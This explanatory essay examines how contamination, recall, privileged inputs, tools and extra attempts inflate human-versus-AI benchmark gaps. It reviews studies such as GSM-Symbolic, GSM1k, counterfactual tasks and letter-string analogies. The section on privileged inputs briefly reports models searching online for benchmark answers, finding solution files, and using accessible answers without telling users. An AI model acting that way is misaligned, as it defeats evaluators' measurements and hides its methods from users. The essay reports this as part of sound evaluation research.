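# Separating Information Access from Reasoning Ability in Comparisons of Humans and AI

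## What a score comparison between humans and AI measures

Comparisons between people and artificial intelligence usually come down to two scores. A group of people and an AI system take the same test, or similar ones, and a paper or press release reports the difference. The *headline gap* is that published difference, before anyone has equalised the conditions on the two sides. It sometimes reflects a difference in reasoning ability, but it can also arise because one side had information that the other lacked, had stored the answers beforehand, or worked faster and tried more often. Any of these causes can produce the same two scores.

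Most AI systems that people now test this way are built around a language model, and much of the difficulty comes from the several ways information gets into the model.

### How information gets into a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each position, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of Peru end up in the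 weights because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them by hand. In the second stage, post-training, developers use sample answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions to make the program answer questions rather than just continue text. Post-training also gets many recent models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix that includes material from the public internet, datasets that are not all publicly available, and synthetic text that other models wrote.

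A trained model stores information in its weights, which have limited capacity, not in a searchable library of documents. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, far less than the text used to train it. (They measured much smaller models, so this is a rough guide at best.) Models also memorize some texts word for word much more fully than others. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorized most of several books, and a few of them whole, while little beyond the copyright notice could be extracted for other books.

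Models often learn facts without memorizing their wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where a model can complete a training passage exactly, from factual memorization, where it can reproduce the content in different words. Developers can also train models to avoid exact copying. The method in *Apertus* (2025) masks some tokens during training, and it kept verbatim recall of repeated book passages at baseline level. So a model's failure to recite a document is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the document's contents.

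A model's *training cut-off* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a cut-off of January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, so its weights held little or no trace of about five months of events before the release. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cut-off often differs a great deal from the published one, and differs between sources within the same training data, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find the cut-off either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists August 2023 as the developer's date for Claude 3 Opus and 2021 as the model's own answer.

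In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but new information can still arrive through the input. A user can paste in documents, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a capacity of one million tokens for each of its latest models, enough for several novels. A search tool can fetch web pages while the model works. The developer can also add standing instructions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5 that informs the model of certain events after its cut-off and tells it to look for newer information when it can search. A correct answer about a recent event might therefore come from the instructions or a web page, and one about an older event from the weights, but the answer itself may not show its source.

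A *harness* is the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools, memory and permitted actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an AI agent (a system that uses tools over many steps) measures the harness and the model together. Two teams can run the same model in different harnesses and get different scores.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Take GSM8K, a well-known benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Researchers observe only the matches. To get from there to "reasoning" they need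 an argument that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, a property that goes by the name of construct validity. Bean and colleagues note that reasoning is hard to separate from existing knowledge in, for instance, common-sense questions. They suggest testing the necessary knowledge on its own first, so that a wrong answer from ignorance does not pass for a failure of reasoning. (There is also the older distinction between competence and performance, what a system is able to do as against what it shows under particular test conditions.)

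A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on a test, under stated conditions. Without a reference point like this, a score of 10% could be dismal or excellent. This is one reason *Best Practice* (2026) recommends baselines when the aim is to compare AI with alternatives. The guide is for outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

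The definition includes "stated group" and "stated conditions" because both can greatly affect the human score. On a chemistry test, specialists will score differently from passers-by, and their own scores will differ depending on whether they have five minutes or a day. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions under which they worked, and any important difference from the AI's test. Reports often give much less information than this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 mentioned a time limit.

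The best-known hazard on the model's side is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Public benchmarks are prone to it because people copy the questions, discuss them and post solutions, all of which may end up in the next round of training data. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, familiarity with a benchmark's format can also raise a score above what a system would get on unseen material. Keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk of contamination.

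### Four things that a headline gap can mix

A *privileged input* is information about the task that one side receives and the other does not, or must spend effort to get. If two people guess what is inside a sealed parcel and only one has the packing slip, the slip is a privileged input. In a test of AI, it can be a written summary of facts that a person would have had to find, or a web page that only the model's harness can access. Sometimes the access is accidental, as when models have searched online for benchmark answers or found solution files in the test environment. Anthropic has also deliberately built programming tasks in which the answer was accessible, for example in a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, to measure how often Claude used it without telling the user.

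*Recall* is producing an answer, or most of it, from material stored earlier. An everyday example is an exam candidate who has already seen the questions. Contamination puts a model in the same position, but recall includes more than answering leaked questions or copying word for word. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction, which typically fails when the wording changes by more than a little, and "comprehension" for correct answers that survive rewording. A model that can name the fallacy of arguing from ignorance however the question is phrased has still supplied a stored definition, so its answer also counts as recall.

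Speed can raise a score without better reasoning, because a faster solver can make more attempts in the same time. For AI systems, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem one time in five would then have an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model may repeat its mistakes, and a person or program still has to recognise the correct answer among the ten. Even so, comparing a model's pass@10 score with the score of people who had one try gives the model an advantage from the extra attempts.

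*Reasoning* means combining available information to reach an answer that wasn't already stored. For example, two travellers might be given the same railway timetable and the same amount of time to find a route that arrives before noon with two changes. The timetable doesn't state the route. If only one traveller finds it, a difference in reasoning is a plausible explanation.

These causes overlap. The candidate who saw the exam paper had a privileged input last week and uses recall today. Reasoning also nearly always draws on recall, as when someone works out 17 × 24 in their head by combining remembered times tables. A researcher also can't simply subtract the causes from a gap one by one. Suppose a model answers 90 questions out of 100 and people average 70, but 15 of the questions were in the model's training data. The model got all 15 right and people averaged 8. On the remaining 85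 questions, the model scores 88% and people 73%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 15. This doesn't show that contamination caused the missing five points, because the model might have solved some of those 15 questions anyway, and the remaining 85 may be harder or easier for people than the 15 removed. To find out how much contamination contributed, a researcher has to change something about the test and run it again.

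### "Closed-book" for a person and for a model

AI researchers borrowed the term "closed-book" from school exams, where it means that candidates can't bring in their notes. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares a system that can consult an external collection of texts to a candidate in an open-book exam. In closed-book question answering, the model has no such collection, so its answers must come from its parameters. Companies still run tests of this kind. Anthropic, for example, asks its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up online.

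The same closed-book rule leaves a person and a model with very different information to draw on. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, four hours a day, for forty years gets through nearly 900 million words and forgets most of them. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, which may include the textbook behind the exam, past papers with their marking schemes, and perhaps the exam itself. Much of what the public web held before the training cut-off has already shaped the model's weights, and switching off web search doesn't undo that. On a subject that the web covers well, a closed-book rule will therefore usually disadvantage the person more than the model. On last week's news, the person has the advantage, because someone who has read the newspapers knows things that the model's weights cannot contain.

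The term "open-book" is also imprecise because it doesn't specify what a candidate may consult. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares a passage from a model's training data to a textbook, and a passage tailored to the question to the answer booklet. A candidate with the textbook and a candidate with the answer booklet are both taking an open-book test, but they are hardly on equal terms.

Recall is a legitimate part of expertise. Clients pay for it when a doctor recognises a rash from a case ten years ago or a lawyer remembers the right precedent. If the aim is to learn whether a system can answer familiar kinds of questions, it may not matter much where the answers come from. It matters a great deal when someone infers from the score that the system will cope with a problem whose answer nobody has stored. Interpreting a particular gap between human and AI scores requires establishing how much of it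 comes from access to information and how much from reasoning ability.

Some researchers alter familiar questions, write new ones or control what each side learns beforehand. Others study problems that nobody had solved. Evidence also comes from games, medical diagnosis, and tests that vary time, attempts and tools. Forecasting is another source, provided that researchers can keep out information from after the supposed forecast date (temporal leakage).

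## Arguments over what makes a comparison fair

To measure how much of a performance gap between humans and AI comes from reasoning, researchers must first decide which other differences to remove. Some can't be removed in practice, such as exam nerves, which can't be reproduced in a computer. It is harder to decide which differences are part of the ability being tested and which are only circumstances of the test.

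### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed the distinction between competence and performance from psychologists, who already used it to compare adults with infants or chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys without seeming to know that things fall, but this may only be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if they had expected them to fall.

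The same approach can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be only because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. To test this, researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which strengthened the explanation that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language.

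Firestone was mainly worried about machines that fail tests for superficial reasons. The same logic applies equally when people score lower, perhaps only because they have forgotten a fact such as a boiling point.

He proposed three remedies. Researchers can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on people, or give each side a task adapted to it.

Giving image-recognition networks human-like visual limits helped researchers test whether images altered to fool networks also affect people. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network label a cat as a dog. This doesn't prove that networks and people process images very differently, because screens lose fine detail and eyes lose more, so the change may never reach the person's brain. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) therefore placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and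 looked for alterations that still produced the wrong label. The successful alterations gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) later reported that even subtle alterations systematically influence human judgments.

Another apparent difference between people and networks disappeared when the task was adapted. Ullman and colleagues had found that people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small cropped patch drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size, while a network's accuracy declines gradually. However, Ullman's team had picked the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues picked them by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy dropped just as sharply.

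Some researchers have argued for placing machine-like limits on people, and others have contested this. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested such a limit with 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, confidently labels as familiar objects. One is a round golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel. A person would call it a golden blob, but AlexNet can only choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include that description. The researchers therefore restricted people's choices too. They showed 200 participants each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the other patterns, and asked which the machine had chosen. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a harder version, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice ("pretzel" for the golden blob),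 and people still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the patterns. When they could choose among all 48 labels, about nine participants in ten agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict. On this account, much of the apparent gap between human and machine vision came from the answer format.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounds. A participant guessing among the 48 labels would be expected to match AlexNet on one of the 48 patterns, so anyone who matched it on just two counted as agreeing with it. The average participant matched it on about five patterns, or 10%, and nobody matched it on half. The team then retested ten of the patterns with alternative labels chosen to be more plausible. For a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet labels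 a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can contain a glowing orange curve. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% in a group given randomly chosen alternatives.

Both teams restricted people to a list of labels, as Firestone recommends, but reached nearly opposite conclusions. AlexNet chooses among 1,000 labels, so any shorter list for people is a compromise, and here the choice of labels largely determined the result.

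Some differences are harder to explain away. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People learn one such problem from six examples, but the best network had made no significant progress on it after a million. People and networks chose between the same two labels, and imposing human-like limits on the networks could hardly have helped them. Firestone accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability, but argues that few superficial explanations remain, which is about as much as this kind of study can establish.

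### Seven kinds of fairness

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) gave a fuller list of what a comparison might equalise. They sorted the complaints that follow when a program beats people at a game into seven dimensions.

Input fairness means that both sides receive the same information in the same form. In a video game, a person sees one screen and may have to click on a unit to learn its health, while a program may receive the health of every unit as a list of numbers. Output fairness means that both sides can take the same actions with the same speed and precision. Both kinds of fairness were disputed in the StarCraft and Dota matches. Experience fairness requires the same amount of practice, and knowledge fairness requires the same access to material that others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings.

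Compute fairness, or equal processing power, is hard even to define. It could be measured in watts, neurons, money or the number of positions examined, and the result would be different for each. Psychological fairness would require both sides to be equally prone to fear and fatigue. Common-sense fairness concerns what players know from outside the game, such as that coins are usually worth collecting and dragons worth avoiding. People had a large advantage in this kind of knowledge in 2019.

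Input, knowledge and common sense all concern information, and much of recall comes from experience. Contests between people rarely equalise most of these dimensions. Sports regulate input and output through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but Canaan and colleagues observe that people treat the other dimensions as part of a player's skill. People praise a grandmaster for memorising more openings than her opponent, but complain when a program has the same advantage.

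They conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. If a Go program had eyes with a blind spot, a hand to move the stones, and no more practice than a professional could fit into a career, someone could still object that it never went to school or isn't afraid of losing. If fairness means equality on all seven dimensions, the conclusion follows, because removing every such objection would produce an artificial person.

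But requiring a match on all seven dimensions would make every contest between people unfair too, since two human professionals don't match on all of them either. A comparison that equalised everything affecting the score would also have nothing left to measure, because ability affects the score. The researcher has to leave some differences alone, and which ones depends on the question. A factory choosing between a program and a night shift has no reason to handicap the program for never getting tired, but a psychologist who wants to compare reasoning does.

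Partial controls can still be useful, as Canaan and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often build versions that need less human expertise or practice, or that react more slowly. A single control can also show that an advantage wasn't necessary. If a program keeps winning after its developers slow it to human reaction times, superhuman reactions weren't necessary for winning, even if the other dimensions remain unequal. A single control is much less useful for measuring how much an advantage contributed, because advantages interact. For example, fast reactions help a program little if it receives its information late.

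### Bias in favour of people

Even a careful list of dimensions doesn't help much if the researcher misjudges what people can do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) accuses critics of AI of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of a mental capacity with an exaggerated view of how well people do at it.

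He responds to four complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, that strange images trick them, that nobody can interpret their decisions, and that they exploit the scoring rule instead of solving the problem. In each case he argues that people are not so different. As an example of exploiting the scoring rule, a program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus points. Human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues for a small reward, and nobody concludes that they failed to understand the game. On interpretability, he cites experiments on "choice blindness," in which people pick one option, receive another after a distraction, and then readily explain why they chose the one they were given.

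The complaint about data is the one most directly about access to information. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000. Buckner answers that critics undercount human experience. They might count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, although the baby has seen the toy from many angles and its brain will replay the experience during sleep. He suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer figure. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, so the higher figure depends on the replay. Successive glimpses of a toy are also nearly identical, so it's unclear how many should count as separate examples. Buckner admits that the counting is difficult, and his argument weakens the claim that people learn from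 almost nothing without showing how to convert between human and machine experience. The rebuttal about strange images also relies partly on Zhou and Firestone, so the problems that Dujmović and colleagues found apply to it too.

Buckner also worries about Firestone's approach. People can define a competence in different ways, which can make a disagreement about what to value look like a disagreement about facts. He mentions critics for whom "real" learning requires the ability to justify what one has learned from formal definitions. By that standard, children never really learn to walk. Similarly, two people can disagree about what the same scores show if one reserves "reasoning" for explicit step-by-step deduction and the other applies it to any correct answer to a new problem.

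Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, update the argument for language models and describe two mistakes. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking the possibility that a model failed for a reason unrelated to the ability under test. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a model's success because it didn't use a human method. They argue that a model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if its method differs from the one children learn.

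Their clearest example of auxiliary oversight concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in such sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen (2024) put a few worked examples into the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns about comparisons in which only the people get practice trials.

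In a dispute over grammar tests, each side said the other had tested people and models unequally. Dentella and colleagues had asked both whether English sentences were grammatical, and the models did badly. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, noticed that the models had answered an open-ended question, while people had pressed one of two keys. When they gave the models the question that people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people, though two older models stayed near chance. They also compared the probabilities that models assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which nobody can measure in people. In a reply cited in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued that applying different standards to people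 and models overestimates AI performance.

Appeals to auxiliary factors can be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf offer a partial answer in their discussion of the grammar tests, where they say that a demand is real if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The same rule works for people. Having to remember drug doses may lower a doctor's score, but it is separate from diagnosing the patient, so it is an auxiliary demand in a test of reasoning. If the test is whether the doctor can practise without a reference book, remembering doses is part of the ability being tested. Examiners therefore have to decide which ability they are testing before they can apply the rule.

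Stored answers can even hide reasoning, at least in small networks. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2), and it developed a general method. But it had also memorised particular sums, which kept its score on new sums low until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf anticipate the objection that such a competence is merely fragile. They answer that researchers can isolate the working method inside the network, which a behavioural test could not do.

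### Notebooks, search engines and chess masters

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) gave a reason to hesitate before taking away someone's outside aids to see what they can do alone. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains the argument, the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so it is part of his memory, and his mind extends beyond his brain. If that's right, a closed-book exam takes away part of Otto's memory but none of Inga's.

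Clark and Chalmers count an external object as part of a mind only under certain conditions. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) lists the main ones: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically endorses what he reads there. The paper applies the idea to AI agents and draws the boundary by speed. A memory store inside the agent's own process responds in about 100 microseconds and could count as working memory, while a store across a network takes about 110 milliseconds and remains an outside tool, as web search would by the same test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds the automatic endorsement condition a problem for people who use language models. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people ought to check a model's answers, so a person who uses a model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind.

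Canaan and colleagues object that this argument leads to an absurd result. If a chess program counts as part of the person who uses it, the same program could choose the moves on both sides of a match between "human" and "AI". This is a good objection if the question is who plays better chess, but a weaker one if the question is what people can achieve with the tools they normally have. Clark and Chalmers describe a person and a device as forming a "coupled system" (quoted in *Making AI Intelligible*, 2024). Their argument gives a reason to test such systems whole, but it doesn't make the result a measure of the person's own reasoning.

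Research on chess players suggests that stored information and reasoning are hard to separate in the human mind, too. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost almost all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The usual explanation is that masters have stored many familiar arrangements of pieces, which also help them find good moves. Masters also calculate, so this is only part of their skill. Canaan and colleagues make a similar distinction in machines between picking a move from a stored table or a trained network and searching through possible continuations. Mathematics may be similar. Buckner cites work by Landy and colleagues in which pattern-matching played a larger part in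 students' demonstrations than one would expect. If skilled people reason partly by recognising stored patterns, then removing everything an expert has stored would also remove part of their reasoning ability, leaving them at a beginner's level.

### Splitting an invented gap

How a team settles these disagreements can affect its results. Suppose a team tests an AI system and a group of technicians on finding faults in factory machinery, then repeats the test under different conditions.

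| Conditions (all figures invented) | AI | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with search, people without references | 76 | 40 | 36 |
| AI with search, people with references | 76 | 60 | 16 |
| AI without search, people without references | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Unseen cases, every needed fact supplied to both | 67 | 62 | 5 |

The headline gap between the AI and the technicians is 36 points. Giving the technicians references narrows it by 20 points, so the team could report that access to information explains 56% of the gap. Taking search away from the AI narrows it by only 6 points, which makes the share 17%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the technicians gain more from references than the AI gains from search, perhaps because the AI's weights already hold much of what is in the manuals.

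The team could average the two reductions and credit 13 points to information, but no test produced that number, and averaging would be the team's own choice of rule. It would do better to state which question it is asking. Technicians normally have manuals at work, so the 16-point gap is the relevant one for a factory owner. The 30-point gap measures the difference in what each side can do from memory.

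In the last row the gap shrinks by 31 points, or 86%, but that may not all come from the information supplied, because the team also changed the cases. The AI's score fell from 76 to 67 even though it received everything it needed, which might mean that it had recalled answers to some of the old cases, or that the new ones were harder. The team could help separate the two changes by also running the unseen cases under the original conditions, with search for the AI and no references for people. If the gap there were 20 points, the change of cases would account for 16 of the 31 points and the supplied facts for the other 15.

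Even the remaining 5 points may not come entirely from better reasoning. The AI may have been trained on thousands of fault reports that a sheet of facts can't replace, and these could help with new cases that follow old patterns. The technicians may have been tired by the sixtieth case, or had too little time to read the sheet properly. Chance alone could also explain the gap. If each score came from 100 independent answers, marked right or wrong, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points.

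The true difference in reasoning could also be larger than 5 points, because whoever wrote the fact sheet had already decided which facts mattered, and that is often the hardest part of fault-finding.

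## Altered and newly written questions

The team in the factory example changed two things at once. Many researchers avoid that problem by changing only the question. Suppose a model has stored "42 eggs" from an answer key on the web. If researchers change the number of eggs the farmer starts with, the stored answer is wrong, but anyone who works the problem out should do about as well as before. A lower score on the altered question is evidence that the model recalled the original answer, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else the alteration changed.

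### New numbers and newly written twins

GSM8K, the grade-school word problems described earlier, has been public since 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then ran 25 models on them. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and averaged 94.9% on the new versions. Google's small Gemma 2 9B dropped from 87.0% to 79.1%. o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers), dropped from 96.0% to 92.7%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

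Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. All the models took the same 100 originals, so this pattern could have arisen because those questions happened to contain easier numbers. The new versions do have more three-digit answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues checked separately that models such as Gemma 2 rarely make mistakes with numbers of that size. The team's significance test also treated the original score as exact, even though a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued for a test that allows for this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in their appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under such a test.

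Some of their other alterations made the problems harder for any solver. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate drops after ten minutes. When the team added two more conditions to problems like this, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview stayed above 90%. Each added condition requires more steps to solve, so a model's accuracy can fall even if it hasn't memorised anything.

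The most quoted alteration adds an irrelevant remark. Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. With such remarks added, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. A pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason might subtract the kiwis too. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested no pupils, so their results don't establish whether the models were easier to mislead than pupils are.

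Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care to match difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model, and kept the resulting set, GSM1k, private. They then checked how well the two sets matched. Fourteen people who hadn't written any of the problems solved as many as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.4 of the new ones and 4.1 of the old. In another check, 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

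The new problems were if anything slightly easier, so a model that does worse on them has probably had some exposure to the old ones. The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k, and nearly every Phi and Mistral model scored at least somewhat lower. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to drop further. This fits partial memorisation, but the relationship was modest (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Contaminated models could still do arithmetic, since Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

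The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Either their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone. If they are right, an unchanged score doesn't show that a model never saw the original questions.

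### Changed rules

Changing the numbers in a question doesn't change the method for solving it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead changed the rules, in 11 "counterfactual" tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in unfamiliar number bases. In base 10, 25 + 37 is 62. In base 9, a column carries over when it reaches nine, so 5 + 7 gives 3 with 1 to carry, and the sum is 63. The procedure is the same, but sums memorised in base 10 no longer help.

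GPT-4, prompted to work step by step, got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. Misunderstanding the instructions explains little of this gap, because in a separate check GPT-4 could name the next number in base 9 nine times out of ten. In a chess task, the model judged whether a sequence of opening moves was legal, and guessing would score 50%. It scored 87.8% with the normal starting position. After Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops, it scored 53.6%, although it could identify where the swapped pieces stood.

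Wu and colleagues admit that base 9 might be harder than base 10, since its sums tend to have slightly more digits, but difficulty doesn't explain the pattern across bases. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The two are about equally awkward for a person, but base 8 is much more common in training text because programmers use it. The gap therefore points to exposure as the cause. It also means that some of the altered tasks were not new to the models, so the measured drops are too small.

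The drop also depended on preparation. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so the examples supplied most of what was missing in the first test. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would also do worse on the altered tasks under a fixed time limit, but could cope if they had time to think and revise. That is plausible for base 9, where most adults would start by counting on their fingers, but the study had no human participants to test it.

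### The letter-string dispute

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles to study analogy, the ability to see that two different situations share a structure. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy tests. On letter strings, GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem.

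Critics suspected that GPT-3 did well on alphabet-based analogy problems because the alphabet is so common in English text. To test this, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models and people problems with fictional alphabets. Some had between 2 and 20 letters out of order, and others consisted of symbols. Each problem displayed its alphabet. On the simplest problems, the 263 people recruited online did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did worse with the fictional ones, especially those made of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people scored 75.4% and GPT-4 45.2%. On problems with one added complication, such as a reversed sequence, people also did much worse with symbols, so a study that tested only models might have attributed that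 drop to a weakness of machines.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models had trouble counting, not drawing analogies. They argued that solving problems in a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position, which language models of the time did badly. They gave such problems to 99 people, and a harder set, in which the sequences skip a letter, to another 97. GPT-4 did worse than the people, but a version that could write and run code did about as well as they did, using the code to look up letters' positions. Their argument treats counting as an irrelevant demand, like the auxiliary demands discussed in the previous section.

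Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. They argue that a solver only has to see which letter comes next in the alphabet on the page, and in their checks GPT-4 could do this every time, even for letters that had moved. This reply is strong for puzzles that go one letter along, but weaker for those that skip letters. On one type of skipping problem, the version with code got nine out of ten wrong, and it did not use the code to measure the gap in any of those nine.

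Webb and colleagues' experiment also changed two things at once. They told the plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the written steps. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve many of the altered puzzles when it could use code and write out its reasoning, but not why the plain version failed.

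### Subtracting the human drop

Because people took the altered items too, a researcher can estimate how much of the AI's drop is due to extra difficulty. Suppose an AI system scores 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while people score 80% and 77% (all four figures are invented). People lost 3 points, which suggests that the new questions are about that much harder for anyone. The calculation is:

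(AI old − AI new) − (human old − human new) = (90 − 78) − (80 − 77) = 12 − 3 = 9 points

This equals how much the AI's lead shrinks, here from 10 points to 1. Economists use the same calculation to evaluate policies and call it difference in differences.

The 9 points measure what the AI gained from exposure to the old questions only if several assumptions hold. Any extra difficulty must lower both sides' scores by the same number of points, which fails if, say, longer wording tires people but not the model. People must not have seen the old questions, or part of their own drop is lost recall and the subtraction removes too much. The model must not have trained on questions very similar to the new ones, or some recall survives and the estimate is too low. Scores must also not be near 100%, because a system that finds the test very easy may not lose points when the questions get harder. Even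 if these assumptions hold, the estimate has sampling error. If each of the four scores came from 100 independent answers, the standard error of the estimate would be nearly 8 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 1,500 answers per score.

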